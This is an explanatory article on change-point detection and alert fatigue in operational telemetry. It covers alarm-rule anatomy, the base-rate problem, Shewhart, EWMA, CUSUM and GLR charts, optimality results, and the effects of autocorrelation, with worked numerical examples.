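# Change-point detection and alert fatigue in operational telemetry

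## How monitoring turns measurements into alarms

Operational telemetry is the stream of measurements that a computer system reports about itself, such as how many requests arrived in the last minute, how much work is waiting and how many attempts failed. Large online services produce far more of these measurements than anyone could watch, so their operators write rules that test the measurements automatically and alert a person when a result looks wrong.

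Change-point detection identifies when the behaviour of a series changes, such as when an error rate that has stayed near 0.1% for weeks rises to 2%. A good detector signals soon after the change and stays quiet through ordinary fluctuation, but making it more sensitive to real changes also tends to produce more false alarms. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. It can make even a statistically sound detector ineffective in practice.

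Much of the vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), in which software engineers run a service and write programs to replace the manual work of running it. SRE began in 2003 with a team of seven, according to its founder's *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject. Google caps operational work, which includes answering alarms, at half of these engineers' time. An alarm rule that calls them needlessly takes time they need to fix the cause of those calls.

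### Rates, queue depths and error counts

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four "golden signals" for any service with users: traffic, errors, saturation (how full the service is) and latency (how long a request takes). Most of what follows concerns three measurements that partly capture these signals. A rate is the number of events per unit of time, such as requests per second. A queue depth is the number of tasks waiting, and an error count is the number of failed attempts.

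Programs usually report events as a counter, a running total that only goes up. The monitoring system reads the total at intervals and calculates a rate by dividing the increase between readings by the time elapsed. Queue depth is a gauge, a level that can rise or fall. Because a gauge reading shows only the current level, detection can miss a queue that fills and drains between two readings, whereas a counter's next reading still includes every request that arrived in between.

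Queues can also turn a small increase in traffic into a large backlog. Suppose a service can process 100 messages a second, and arrivals rise from 100 to 110 a second. That increase might pass for normal variation, but the queue grows by ten messages every second. After an hour it holds 36,000, and a new message waits six minutes. According to Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, the company's engineers pay particular attention to the age of waiting messages because it quickly shows that a system has fallen behind.

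Most alarm rules divide errors by requests, because twelve failures out of twenty requests is a different event from twelve out of a million. The error count also depends on how failure is defined. A server can return a success code with the wrong content, and a count of failure codes will miss it.

### One alarm, from sample to response

Google's *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data* describes a rule for a group of web servers that shows most of the steps from measurement to alarm. The first step is sampling. Borgmon, Google's monitoring system at the time, fetched every server's counters at fixed intervals and stored each value with a timestamp. It also recorded whether each server had replied, so that engineers could write rules about missing data.

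To test the measurements, Borgmon computed each server's request and error rates over the last ten minutes, added them up across the group and divided errors by requests. The rule required this ratio to exceed 1% and errors to exceed one per second. In Google's worked example, the ratio is 15%, but the alert does not fire because there are only 0.6 errors per second. The second condition is useful for quiet services. If a service gets ten requests an hour, a single failure brings the ratio for that hour to 10%, and few teams would want to wake someone for it.

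Rules of this sort have much the same anatomy everywhere. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, a study of alerts at a large internet company, list these parts:

- the query, which selects and combines the data (here, the error ratio and the error rate);
- the condition, which the result must meet (above 1%, and above one per second);
- the evaluation interval, or how often the software checks the rule, and the required duration, or how long the condition must hold before the alert fires (two minutes in Google's rule);
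- annotations, which give the responder some explanation.

Measurements near a threshold tend to flap, crossing it back and forth, and one failed collection can look like a fault. The required duration filters out these brief signals, and Google typically sets it to at least two checks for that reason. Grafana's *Alert rule evaluation*, part of the manual for a widely used monitoring product, gives a timeline for a rule with a check every 30 seconds and a required duration of 90 seconds. The condition is met at the 1:00 check, which puts the alert in a "pending" state. It is still met at 1:30 and 2:00, and the alert fires at 2:30. Since the fault could have begun at any time after the previous check at 0:30, the alert fires between 90 seconds and two minutes after the fault begins. Prometheus' *Alerting rules*, the manual for an open-source monitoring system that closely resembles Borgmon,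 describes another option that keeps an alert firing for a while after the condition clears, so that a flapping measurement does not produce a string of separate alerts.

One fault can trigger many rules, or one rule on many machines, so the next step is to group the resulting alerts. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* documentation describes a network split that cuts half of a service's instances off from their database. Hundreds of alerts fire, and Alertmanager can combine them into one notification that lists the affected instances. It can also suppress alerts that follow from another alert, such as the other alerts about a cluster once one reports that the whole cluster is unreachable.

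The system then routes what remains. An alert is any notice that a monitoring system produces automatically when a rule is met. A page is an alert that interrupts a person and requires an immediate response. Pages go to the on-call engineer, who must answer them during that shift. A ticket goes into a list of work that can wait, perhaps for a few days. An incident is a problem with the service that needs a coordinated response, and it may produce hundreds of alerts or none. Usage varies, even within one company. Google's introduction uses "alert" only for what needs immediate action, but its monitoring chapter also uses the word for tickets and emails. Some paging products open an "incident" for each event they receive, whether or not anything is wrong.

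Acknowledging a page records that someone has taken responsibility for the problem, but doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Until someone acknowledges the page, the software alerts a list of people in turn. In an example from Datadog's *Escalation policies*, an unanswered page passes to a second person after five minutes. In the paging service PagerDuty, acknowledgement pauses this escalation, but if it expires before the problem is resolved, the incident returns to its triggered state.

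The last step is to act, such as by undoing a recent change, adding capacity or diverting traffic. Google reports that engineers with a prepared playbook restore service roughly three times as fast as those who improvise. Some of Google's AI systems now take this step for minor incidents.

### False alarms against delay

Each time the software checks a rule, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Something needs action | Nothing needs action |
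|---|---|---|
| **The alert fires** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **The alert does not fire** | Missed detection | Correct silence |

Precision and recall summarise the table. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems that produce an alert. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. It also delays the remaining alerts, because a growing fault takes longer to reach the threshold.

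The delay a stricter rule adds depends on how the engineer makes it strict. For example, a service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days has an error budget of 0.1%, the share of requests that may fail. A total outage would use up the budget in about 43 minutes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or targets of this kind) compares several rules for protecting such a budget. The simplest fires when the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, which is 0.1% of ten minutes. But ten minutes at a 0.1% error rate uses only 0.02% of the month's budget. A team could receive 144 of these alerts a day, ignore every one and still meet its target.

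A long required duration is a poor fix because it delays alerts for total outages as much as for low error rates. If errors must stay above the threshold for an hour, a total outage goes unreported for an hour, by which time it has used 140% of the error budget. Any brief return to normal also restarts the clock. Google shows that with a ten-minute duration, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers the alert. A short duration is still a sensible guard against flapping and lost samples.

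Google's preferred rule measures how fast a service is using up its error budget. It pages when errors run at 14.4 times the sustainable rate over both the past hour and the past five minutes. At that rate, the service would use 2% of its monthly budget in an hour. A total outage pushes the hourly average over the threshold in about 52 seconds, while a milder fault takes longer. The five-minute condition stops the alert soon after the errors stop. A low, steady error rate can stay below this threshold indefinitely, so Google adds a page for using 5% of the budget in six hours and a ticket for using 10% in three days. These rules still trade detection speed for fewer false alarms, but the delay now mostly affects less urgent faults.

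### Why an accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms

Precision depends on how rare real incidents are as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose the software checks a rule once a minute for 30 days. That makes 43,200 checks. Suppose also that when nothing is wrong, each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, which sounds excellent. Over the month the rule produces about 43 false alarms. If two real incidents occur and the rule catches both, the on-call engineer receives about 45 alerts, of which two matter:

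precision = 2 / (2 + 43) ≈ 4%

The rule catches every real event and gives the right answer on 99.9% of quiet checks, yet about 24 of every 25 alerts it sends are false. This is the base-rate problem. When events are rare, even a small error rate over a huge number of quiet checks produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Better recall cannot help, because recall is already perfect. For half of the alerts to be real, the chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about one in 21,600 checks.

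A required duration, such as two successive failed checks, prevents fewer false alarms than it would if chance failures were independent. With independence, the probability of two failures in a row would be one in a million, and the month's false alarms would nearly disappear. But an error rate over the past ten minutes, computed every minute, shares nine minutes of data with the rate before it, so one odd burst of errors can make several checks in a row fail. The same overlap means that 43 failed checks might reach the engineer as fewer than 43 separate alerts. The arithmetic shows the scale of the problem, but a real service needs its own measurements.

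Yu and colleagues compared nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at one company with its incident records, and found that some systems generated tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. They attributed much of this to thresholds set so low that normal fluctuation crosses them and to scheduled events such as nightly restarts. Better statistics would help with the thresholds, but a nightly restart is a real change in the data, even though nobody needs to respond to it.

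### What runaway activity looks like

Some faults appear as a step, as when a server breaks and the error rate jumps and stays high. Runaway activity is growth that feeds on itself. In a familiar case, an overloaded service fails some requests, and the callers retry them, which adds to the overload.

Growth depends on how many further actions each action causes. If 100 requests each cause half a request more on average, the following rounds bring 50, 25 and so on, and the total settles at 200. If each causes 1.2 more, the tenth round brings about 620 requests and the twentieth about 3,800. In the telemetry, the second pattern first appears as a rate that rises by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. Queues begin to grow once requests arrive faster than the service can process them. Errors may come only after that, when waiting tasks time out, so a rule based only on errors can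 trigger an alarm late.

Such growth is a problem for any process that waits for a person. Amazon estimates that engaging an operator, finding the cause of a sudden backlog and relieving it might take about 30 minutes. Activity that doubles every five minutes grows 64-fold in that time. The backlog also remains after the repair. In Amazon's example, when work arrives for 30 minutes at ten times the rate the system can process, the backlog takes 300 minutes to clear.

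A population of AI agents could produce this pattern without any retries. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. When one agent's output is another's input, a request can prompt two more, each of which prompts others, at machine speed and without anyone checking whether the work is still useful. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of Google's use of AI in operations, requires agents that touch live systems to have rate limits and automatic cut-offs against "runaway loops". It also warns that AI systems built to respond to anomalies could amplify them. An alert could prompt an agent to act, the action could disturb the measurements, and the disturbance could raise another alert. These design precautions don't show how often such loops occur.

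Every agent in such a loop might be working as intended. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in ordinary software, where a major outage can happen without any component failing. Rules that check each component for errors would detect little, and the first sign of trouble might be the combined rate.

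## Control charts: detecting a shift with Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM

The alarm rules described so far compare a recent value with a threshold that an engineer picked. Statisticians have worked on how to choose such thresholds since the 1920s, when factories began to plot measurements of their products on control charts. A control chart plots a measurement, or a number calculated from it, over time, with limits that show how far it should ordinarily vary. A point outside the limits suggests that the process has changed. The same arithmetic works for a server's error count as for a bolt's diameter, as long as the data behave in roughly the same way.

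Every chart below needs a baseline, which consists of the mean and standard deviation (σ, "sigma") of the readings when nothing is wrong. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter around the mean. The standard formulas also assume that readings are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Service data often break both assumptions, because readings from neighbouring minutes are similar and traffic follows daily cycles.

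### The Shewhart limit

The oldest chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs, uses only the latest reading x. It signals when

x > mean + 3σ, or x < mean − 3σ

When nothing has changed, a normally distributed reading falls outside the three-sigma limits with probability 0.27%. The average run length, or mean number of readings until the chart signals, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370. With one reading a minute, that means a false alarm about every six hours. A good chart has a long average run length before a change and a short one after it.

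If the mean rises by one standard deviation (1σ), the upper limit is 2σ above the new mean, so each reading has a 2.3% chance of crossing it and the average run length falls to 44. If the mean rises by 3σ, half of all readings cross the limit, so the chart signals after two readings on average.

A Shewhart chart is slow to detect small shifts because it ignores earlier readings. Twenty consecutive readings that are all a little high would be strong evidence of a change, but the chart gives no signal if none of them crosses the limit. Engineers sometimes add rules for such patterns, such as signalling after seven successive readings on the same side of the mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on charts that combine past readings, warns that these extra rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

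### The exponentially weighted moving average

The EWMA chart replaces the latest reading with a weighted average of all readings so far. It starts at the baseline mean, and each new reading updates it:

new z = λx + (1 − λ) × old z

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. Random ups and downs partly cancel in the average, so z varies less than single readings do. Its standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which for λ = 0.2 is one third of σ. The chart can therefore use much tighter limits:

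mean ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The multiplier L sets the false-alarm rate. With L = 2.938 and λ = 0.2, the limits are just under 1σ from the mean. They are narrower for the first few readings, when z varies less. A larger λ makes the chart behave more like Shewhart's, and at λ = 1 the two are identical.

### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM chart in 1954. It adds up the amounts by which readings exceed the mean, after subtracting an allowance k from each:

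new S = max(0, old S + x − mean − k)

A CUSUM chart for upward shifts keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. Each reading adds its deviation from the normal mean, minus an allowance k, and S is reset to zero if it would go negative. The chart signals when S reaches the alarm level h. When nothing is wrong, a typical reading lowers S by k, so S keeps returning to zero. If the mean rises by more than k, typical readings raise S until it reaches h. Without the reset, a long quiet period could push S far below zero and delay the response to a later fault.

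This version detects only increases, which is usually enough for error counts. A sudden fall in request rate can mean that users can't reach the service, so for that metric engineers can run a second sum that adds up shortfalls.

The textbook chapter runs all three methods on the same simulated data. Readings have a baseline mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the mean rises by about 6.5 after the seventh reading. These are the values around the change, with the CUSUM in units of σ:

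| Reading number | Reading (limit 65) | EWMA, λ = 0.2 (limit about 54.9) | CUSUM, k = 0.5 (alarm level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 52.7 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | **55.1** | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 55.6 | **5.91** |

The EWMA signals at the third reading after the change. The CUSUM falls just short of its threshold at the fourth and signals at the fifth. No reading comes near the Shewhart limit in the data, which end at reading 15. The EWMA's lead over the CUSUM is due to chance, since the two charts have almost identical average run lengths at these settings.

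### Where the CUSUM formula comes from

The CUSUM formula follows from a standard way of weighing evidence between two hypotheses. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a reading before the change and f₁(x) its density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading is

ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) of a reading x is positive when the reading fits the changed process better and negative when it fits the unchanged one better. If readings are independent, their ratios add up, so the evidence that a change took place just before reading j is ℓ(xⱼ) + ... + ℓ(xₙ), where xₙ is the latest reading.

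Nobody knows j in advance, so the method tries every possible starting point and keeps the largest sum, or zero if all the sums are negative. Call the result W. This sounds like more work with every reading, but it isn't. The best sum that ends at the new reading either extends the previous best sum or starts afresh, which gives

new W = max(0, old W + ℓ(x))

For normal readings whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio works out as

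ℓ(x) = (δ/σ) × (x − mean − δσ/2)

Page's chart adds up this quantity without the constant factor δ/σ, with k equal to half the shift. In the course slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives the same rule and notes that the usual default, k = 0.5σ, targets a shift of 1σ. Among CUSUM charts with the same false-alarm rate, this k gives the shortest delay in detecting that shift.

The derivation also explains why S drifts in different directions before and after a change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), notes that the expected value of ℓ(x) is negative before the change and positive after it. The expected value after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. For a shift of δ standard deviations in the mean of a normal distribution, it equals δ²/2.

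### Average run lengths compared

The textbook chapter calculates average run lengths for two-sided versions of each chart, which detect both rises and falls. The first row shows the average number of readings between false alarms, and the other rows show the average number needed to detect a shift.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, 3σ limits | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ, h = 5σ |
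|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370.4 | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
| 0.5σ | 155.2 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Because it uses more of the data, the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a 1σ shift about four times as fast. The λ = 0.4 EWMA offers the fairest comparison with the Shewhart chart because the two have the same false-alarm rate. The EWMA detects a 1σ shift in 13 readings instead of 44 and takes less than a tenth of a reading longer to detect a 5σ shift.

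The Shewhart chart detects large shifts fastest, so some engineers run it alongside a CUSUM. Together the two charts raise more false alarms than either does alone, so each needs a somewhat stricter limit.

One-sided and two-sided charts are easy to confuse in such tables. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, the statistical software maker SAS lists an average run length of 930.89 readings for the one-sided chart and 465.44 for the two-sided chart when there is no shift. Running the second sum doubles the false alarms but leaves the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift at 10.38 readings.

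A CUSUM can also start above zero. Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982 that operators restart it at h/2 after an attempted repair, in case the repair failed. According to the textbook chapter, if a 1σ shift is already present, this head start cuts the detection delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### A CUSUM for errors per minute

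Suppose a service normally logs 100 errors a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and its operators want to detect a rise in the mean to 110. This is a 1σ shift, and k is half of it, or 5 errors. Each minute the software adds the error count to S, subtracts 105 and resets S to zero if the result is negative. If errors arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution and the exact likelihood-ratio calculation subtracts 104.9, so the normal formula is close enough here.

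The operators still have to choose h. David Siegmund's formula approximates the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM. It uses Δ, the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166, with all quantities in units of σ. The added constant allows for S jumping past its boundaries instead of landing exactly on them.

average run length ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²)

With k = 0.5, Δ is −0.5 when nothing has changed and +0.5 after a 1σ shift. The formula becomes

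- before a change: 2(eᵇ − b − 1)
- after a 1σ shift: 2(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

For h = 5, the formula gives 938 and 10.3, compared with 931 and 10.4 in SAS's table. The table appears to contain a misprint: it lists 350.80 for a one-sided chart with h = 6 and k = 0.25, but the formula gives 251, and SAS's own two-sided figure of 125.40 implies 250.80. The formula is less accurate for large shifts. With h = 5 and a shift of 5σ, it gives 1.3 readings, while SAS gives 1.7. Hawkins's approximation is typically accurate to within 3%.

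Now suppose the team will accept one false alarm in 30 days, or 43,200 minutes:

2(eᵇ − b − 1) = 43,200

The solution is b ≈ 9.98, so h ≈ 8.8σ, or 88 errors. The average delay for a 1σ shift is then 2(9.98 − 1), or about 18 minutes. As a rough check, S rises by an average of 110 − 105 = 5 errors per minute after the shift, and at that rate it takes 17.6 minutes to reach 88.

An upper Shewhart limit with the same false-alarm rate would be 4.07σ above the mean, at about 141 errors, and would take almost 16 hours on average to detect the rise to 110. But if errors jumped to 150, the Shewhart limit would usually detect the jump in the first minute, while the CUSUM would need two or three.

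If a chart averages 30 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% in any 30-day period and about 21% in any week. These figures assume that the waiting time for a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, which Xie and colleagues note is approximately true for charts with high thresholds.

### How delay grows as false alarms become rarer

Repeating the calculation for other false-alarm targets shows that a CUSUM's delay grows little as the target gets stricter. Both charts in this table monitor only for increases, with one reading a minute, and the delays are for a 1σ shift.

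| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM alarm level | CUSUM delay | Shewhart limit | Shewhart delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.4σ | 11 minutes | 3.20σ | 71 minutes |
| 1 week | 7.4σ | 15 minutes | 3.72σ | 5 hours |
| 30 days | 8.8σ | 18 minutes | 4.07σ | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 11.3σ | 23 minutes | 4.62σ | 4.7 days |

Going from one false alarm a day to one a year costs the CUSUM about 12 minutes. When b is large, eᵇ dominates the formula for the false-alarm interval, so b is approximately the natural logarithm of half the interval. The delay is then

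delay ≈ 2 ln(interval/2) − 2

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 minutes, whatever the starting point.

The detection delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the false-alarm interval. For long intervals, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the interval divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is δ²/2 for a shift of δ standard deviations. Halving the shift therefore makes the delay about four times as long. Xie and colleagues give an example with a shift of only 0.1σ, which is invisible in a plot of the raw data. Their CUSUM detects it after 60 samples, much faster than the average of about 250 that Siegmund's formula gives for that threshold. When they halve the threshold to speed up detection, the chart raises a false alarm long before the change.

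### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

These figures show that a CUSUM beats a Shewhart chart on small shifts, but some other method might beat both. Finding the best method requires a definition of "best", because no single rule minimises the average detection delay for every possible time of change. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, defined it by the worst case. Among rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen value γ, the best is the one with the smallest worst-case average delay. The worst case is taken over every possible time of change and every possible series of readings before it.

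Lorden proved that the CUSUM approaches this optimum as γ grows. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of his work, sets out the argument. It begins with a test for a change at one known time, which adds up log-likelihood ratios and signals if the total ever reaches a threshold. Suppose that without a change the test has at most a probability α of ever signalling. Lorden showed that if a fresh copy of the test starts at every reading, and an alarm is raised as soon as any copy signals, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α and the average delay after a change is no longer than that of a single test. Running these copies together is equivalent to running a CUSUM.

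With the CUSUM threshold at log γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ, and the delay is approximately log γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lorden showed that, to a first approximation, no rule with the same bound on false alarms can achieve a shorter delay, so the logarithmic growth in delay is a limit on every method.

The guarantee sets h higher than necessary. In the error-count example, h would be ln 43,200, or 10.7σ, instead of 8.8σ. By Siegmund's formula, false alarms would then occur about every six months instead of every 30 days, and the detection delay would be nearly 22 minutes instead of 18.

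Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's definition, not only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Xie and colleagues explain that this exact result applies to a slightly modified CUSUM, which sets a negative S to zero just before adding the next reading instead of just after. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, reached the same conclusion by showing that the CUSUM is the best response to a particular random process for choosing when the change happens.

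The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- readings are independent;
- all readings before the change follow one known distribution, and all readings after it follow another known distribution;
- the change is abrupt and lasts until the alarm;
- the goal is to minimise the worst-case delay.

Mathematicians have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends the exact result to a class of continuous-time processes. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which conditions each likelihood ratio on the earlier readings and comes close to the optimum when false alarms are rare. This version still requires a good model of the dependence.

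The best chart can depend on the goal. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak averaged the detection delay over the possible readings before the change instead of assuming the worst ones. By that measure, the CUSUM is still close to optimal when false alarms are rare, but variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure come closer. That procedure adds up the evidence for all possible starting points of the change instead of keeping only the largest. The Shewhart chart is optimal for maximising the chance of detecting a change at the first reading after it occurs, which could suit a fault that does most of its damage in the first minute.

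### When the size of the shift is unknown

Operators rarely know how large the next fault will be, so they may choose the wrong k, which delays detection more for small shifts than for large ones. In SAS's one-sided tables, a chart with k = 0.25σ and h = 8σ has a false-alarm interval of 737 readings, similar to the 716 for a chart with k = 1σ and h = 2.5σ. The small-k chart detects a 0.5σ shift in 29 readings on average, against 68 for the large-k chart. At 1σ the two are close, at 11.4 and 13.4 readings. At 3σ the large-k chart is faster, taking 1.9 readings against 3.5.

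The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids the guess by trying every size of shift as well as every starting point. For a normal mean, the best-fitting size is simply the average excess since the supposed start. If m readings have arrived since then, and their excesses over the baseline add up to A standard deviations, the evidence for a change at that point is

A² / (2m)

The detector calculates this value for every possible starting point and signals when the largest one crosses a threshold. Lorden proved that a version of this method also achieves, to a first approximation, the shortest possible detection delay for shifts of any size within a broad family of distributions. The threshold has to be somewhat higher than for a shift of known size, because considering more possible shifts makes it more likely that random variation will resemble one of them.

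The main drawback of the GLR is computation, because it generally has to revisit past readings, while a CUSUM only updates one stored number with each reading. Xie and colleagues describe versions that search only a recent window. Another option is to consider only a few sizes of shift, which amounts to running several CUSUMs side by side with different values of k.

### Slow drifts

Runaway growth and gradual leaks don't produce the sudden step that the theorems assume. If the mean in the error-count example rises by 0.1 errors every minute, the total rise stays below the allowance of 5 errors for the first 50 minutes, so a typical reading still lowers S. After that, S rises by a little more each minute. Ignoring random variation, it reaches the alarm threshold of 88 after about 92 minutes, when the mean is a little over 109. Random variation usually triggers the alarm somewhat earlier.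 A Shewhart chart with its limit at 141 errors would typically take more than three hours to raise an alarm.

A CUSUM chart with a smaller allowance, k, starts accumulating evidence earlier but needs a higher alarm threshold, h, to keep false alarms equally rare. For more exact figures, *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that calculates average run lengths for EWMA and CUSUM charts when the mean drifts.

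### Live detection and looking back

All of these methods work online, meaning that they test after each reading whether to signal, using only the readings so far. Retrospective detection locates changes in a complete series, for example when engineers review an incident the next day. It can use readings from both sides of a change to date it, and it has no detection delay to minimise.

A retrospective test works poorly as a live alarm if its false-alarm probability applies to only a single analysis. With a 1% false-alarm probability, running the test every minute produces about 14 false alarms a day.

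A CUSUM gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, because the best-fitting starting point is just after S was last at zero. This estimate is poor in the textbook's simulated data. The mean rose after the seventh reading, but S was last at zero at the first and stayed just above zero in between. The GLR, applied to all 15 readings with the baseline fixed at 50, correctly places the change after the seventh reading.

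### Errors in the baseline

The average run lengths above are correct only if the operators know the true mean and standard deviation. In practice they estimate both from past data, and small errors can greatly change how often false alarms occur. In the error-count example, suppose the estimated standard deviation is 9 instead of 10. The software then sets k and h 10% too low, and by Siegmund's formula the average time between false alarms falls from 30 days to about six. An estimated mean of 99 instead of 100 has almost the same effect.

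Errors of this size are common. In the textbook chapter's simulations, a standard estimate of σ from 25 small groups of readings is more than 10% too low about a tenth of the time. The chapter recommends a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that widens the limits to allow for this uncertainty. The method repeatedly resamples the baseline data to find limits that achieve the desired false-alarm interval with 90% probability. In an example with 100 baseline readings, the EWMA multiplier L rises from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that such adjustments delay detection only slightly.

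## Why service metrics break the standard formulas

The run-length formulas in the previous section assume independent readings, a fixed mean and a known, roughly normal distribution. Service metrics often break all three assumptions. A chart designed to raise one false alarm a month may then raise several a day. Most corrections for this problem delay the detection of real changes.

### Readings that depend on one another

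A busy minute tends to follow another busy minute, because queues, retries and long jobs carry over from one to the next. This is autocorrelation. The simplest model of it is the first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), series:

deviation from the mean = φ × previous deviation + new random noise

With φ = 0.5, if one minute has 10 errors above the mean, the next has 5 above the mean on average, and the one after that has 2.5 above it.

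High readings therefore come in runs, and sums of readings vary more than they would if the readings were independent. Over a long stretch, independent readings each add σ² to the variance of the sum. In an AR(1) series, each adds

σ² × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + ...) = σ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

This is the long-run variance, and for φ = 0.5 it is 3σ², three times the naive figure.

Correlation affects a CUSUM badly because the chart is a running sum. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (Chin and Apley, 2008) describes Johnson and Bagshaw's 1974 approximation, which accounts for correlation when calculating a CUSUM's run length. The same idea works for the error-count chart in the previous section, which had a threshold of 8.8σ and averaged 30 days between false alarms. Putting the long-run variance into Siegmund's formula changes its dominant term from exp(b) to exp(b/3), and the average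 time between false alarms falls from 30 days to a few hours. This is a rough estimate, because correlation also changes how far the sum jumps past its boundaries.

A Shewhart chart does not accumulate deviations from one reading to the next, so it performs much better. In *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003) calculated the limits that give an average of 370 readings between false alarms: 2.98σ for φ = 0.5 and 2.71σ for φ = 0.9. The usual 3σ limits are therefore slightly too wide.

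That result holds only if σ measures the spread of all the readings. Neighbouring readings resemble each other, so an estimate based on the differences between them is too small. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, found an example in Shewhart's 1931 book. Shewhart averaged 204 measurements of electrical insulation in groups of four. Eight of the 51 averages fall outside limits based on the variation within the groups. Wieringa allowed for autocorrelation and reached different conclusions about the data.

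Monitoring systems add correlation when they recompute a ten-minute average every minute, because successive windows overlap. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a false-alarm bound that allows for this overlap. If the raw readings are independent, the bound multiplies the variance term by the number of readings in the window, here ten. The bound is cautious, and simulation can give less strict thresholds. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), a study of monitoring with smartphone sensors, found that repeated testing without correction inflated false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests but does not account for the overlap, was stricter than the study's simulated thresholds.

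### What the corrections cost

The most direct remedy is to raise the threshold. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, estimate the long-run variance from training data to set it. In the error-count example, the threshold has to be nearly three times as high to restore the 30-day interval. Detecting a 1σ shift then takes about 47 minutes instead of 18.

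The accuracy of the new threshold depends on the estimate of φ. If engineers estimate 0.4 when the true value is 0.5, the interval between false alarms falls from 30 days to less than a week. Engineers who don't trust any model of the correlation can resample past data in blocks, which keeps neighbouring readings together. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses this method for a CUSUM, adjusting the limit until the resampled data give the desired false-alarm interval.

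Batching replaces several readings with their average. With φ = 0.5, successive ten-minute averages have a correlation of only about 0.08, so the standard formulas work fairly well. But the chart gets a new value only every ten minutes, so it may take that long to detect even a total outage.

In 1988, Alwan and Roberts proposed a third remedy, charting forecast errors. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, describes fitting a time-series model to the data and then plotting the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the model's forecasts. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary limits apply.

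Unfortunately, the forecasts soon adjust to the fault. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the mean jumps by 10 errors. The first residual is 10 higher on average, but the next forecast includes half of the excess, so every later residual is only 5 higher. Chin and Apley's survey calls this effect "forecast recovery". The residuals also vary less than the raw data, but not by enough to make up for it. A shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a lasting shift of only 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals. A CUSUM takes about three times as long to detect a shift of that size, which is about the same delay as a wider limit causes. The residual chart is more likely to catch a large jump at the first reading, however.

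Stronger correlation makes the delay much longer. Chin and Apley simulated EWMA charts on residuals, tuned for each case to average 500 readings between false alarms. They tested a step half the standard deviation of the random noise added at each reading. The charts took 28 readings to detect it when the readings were independent and 354 when φ = 0.9.

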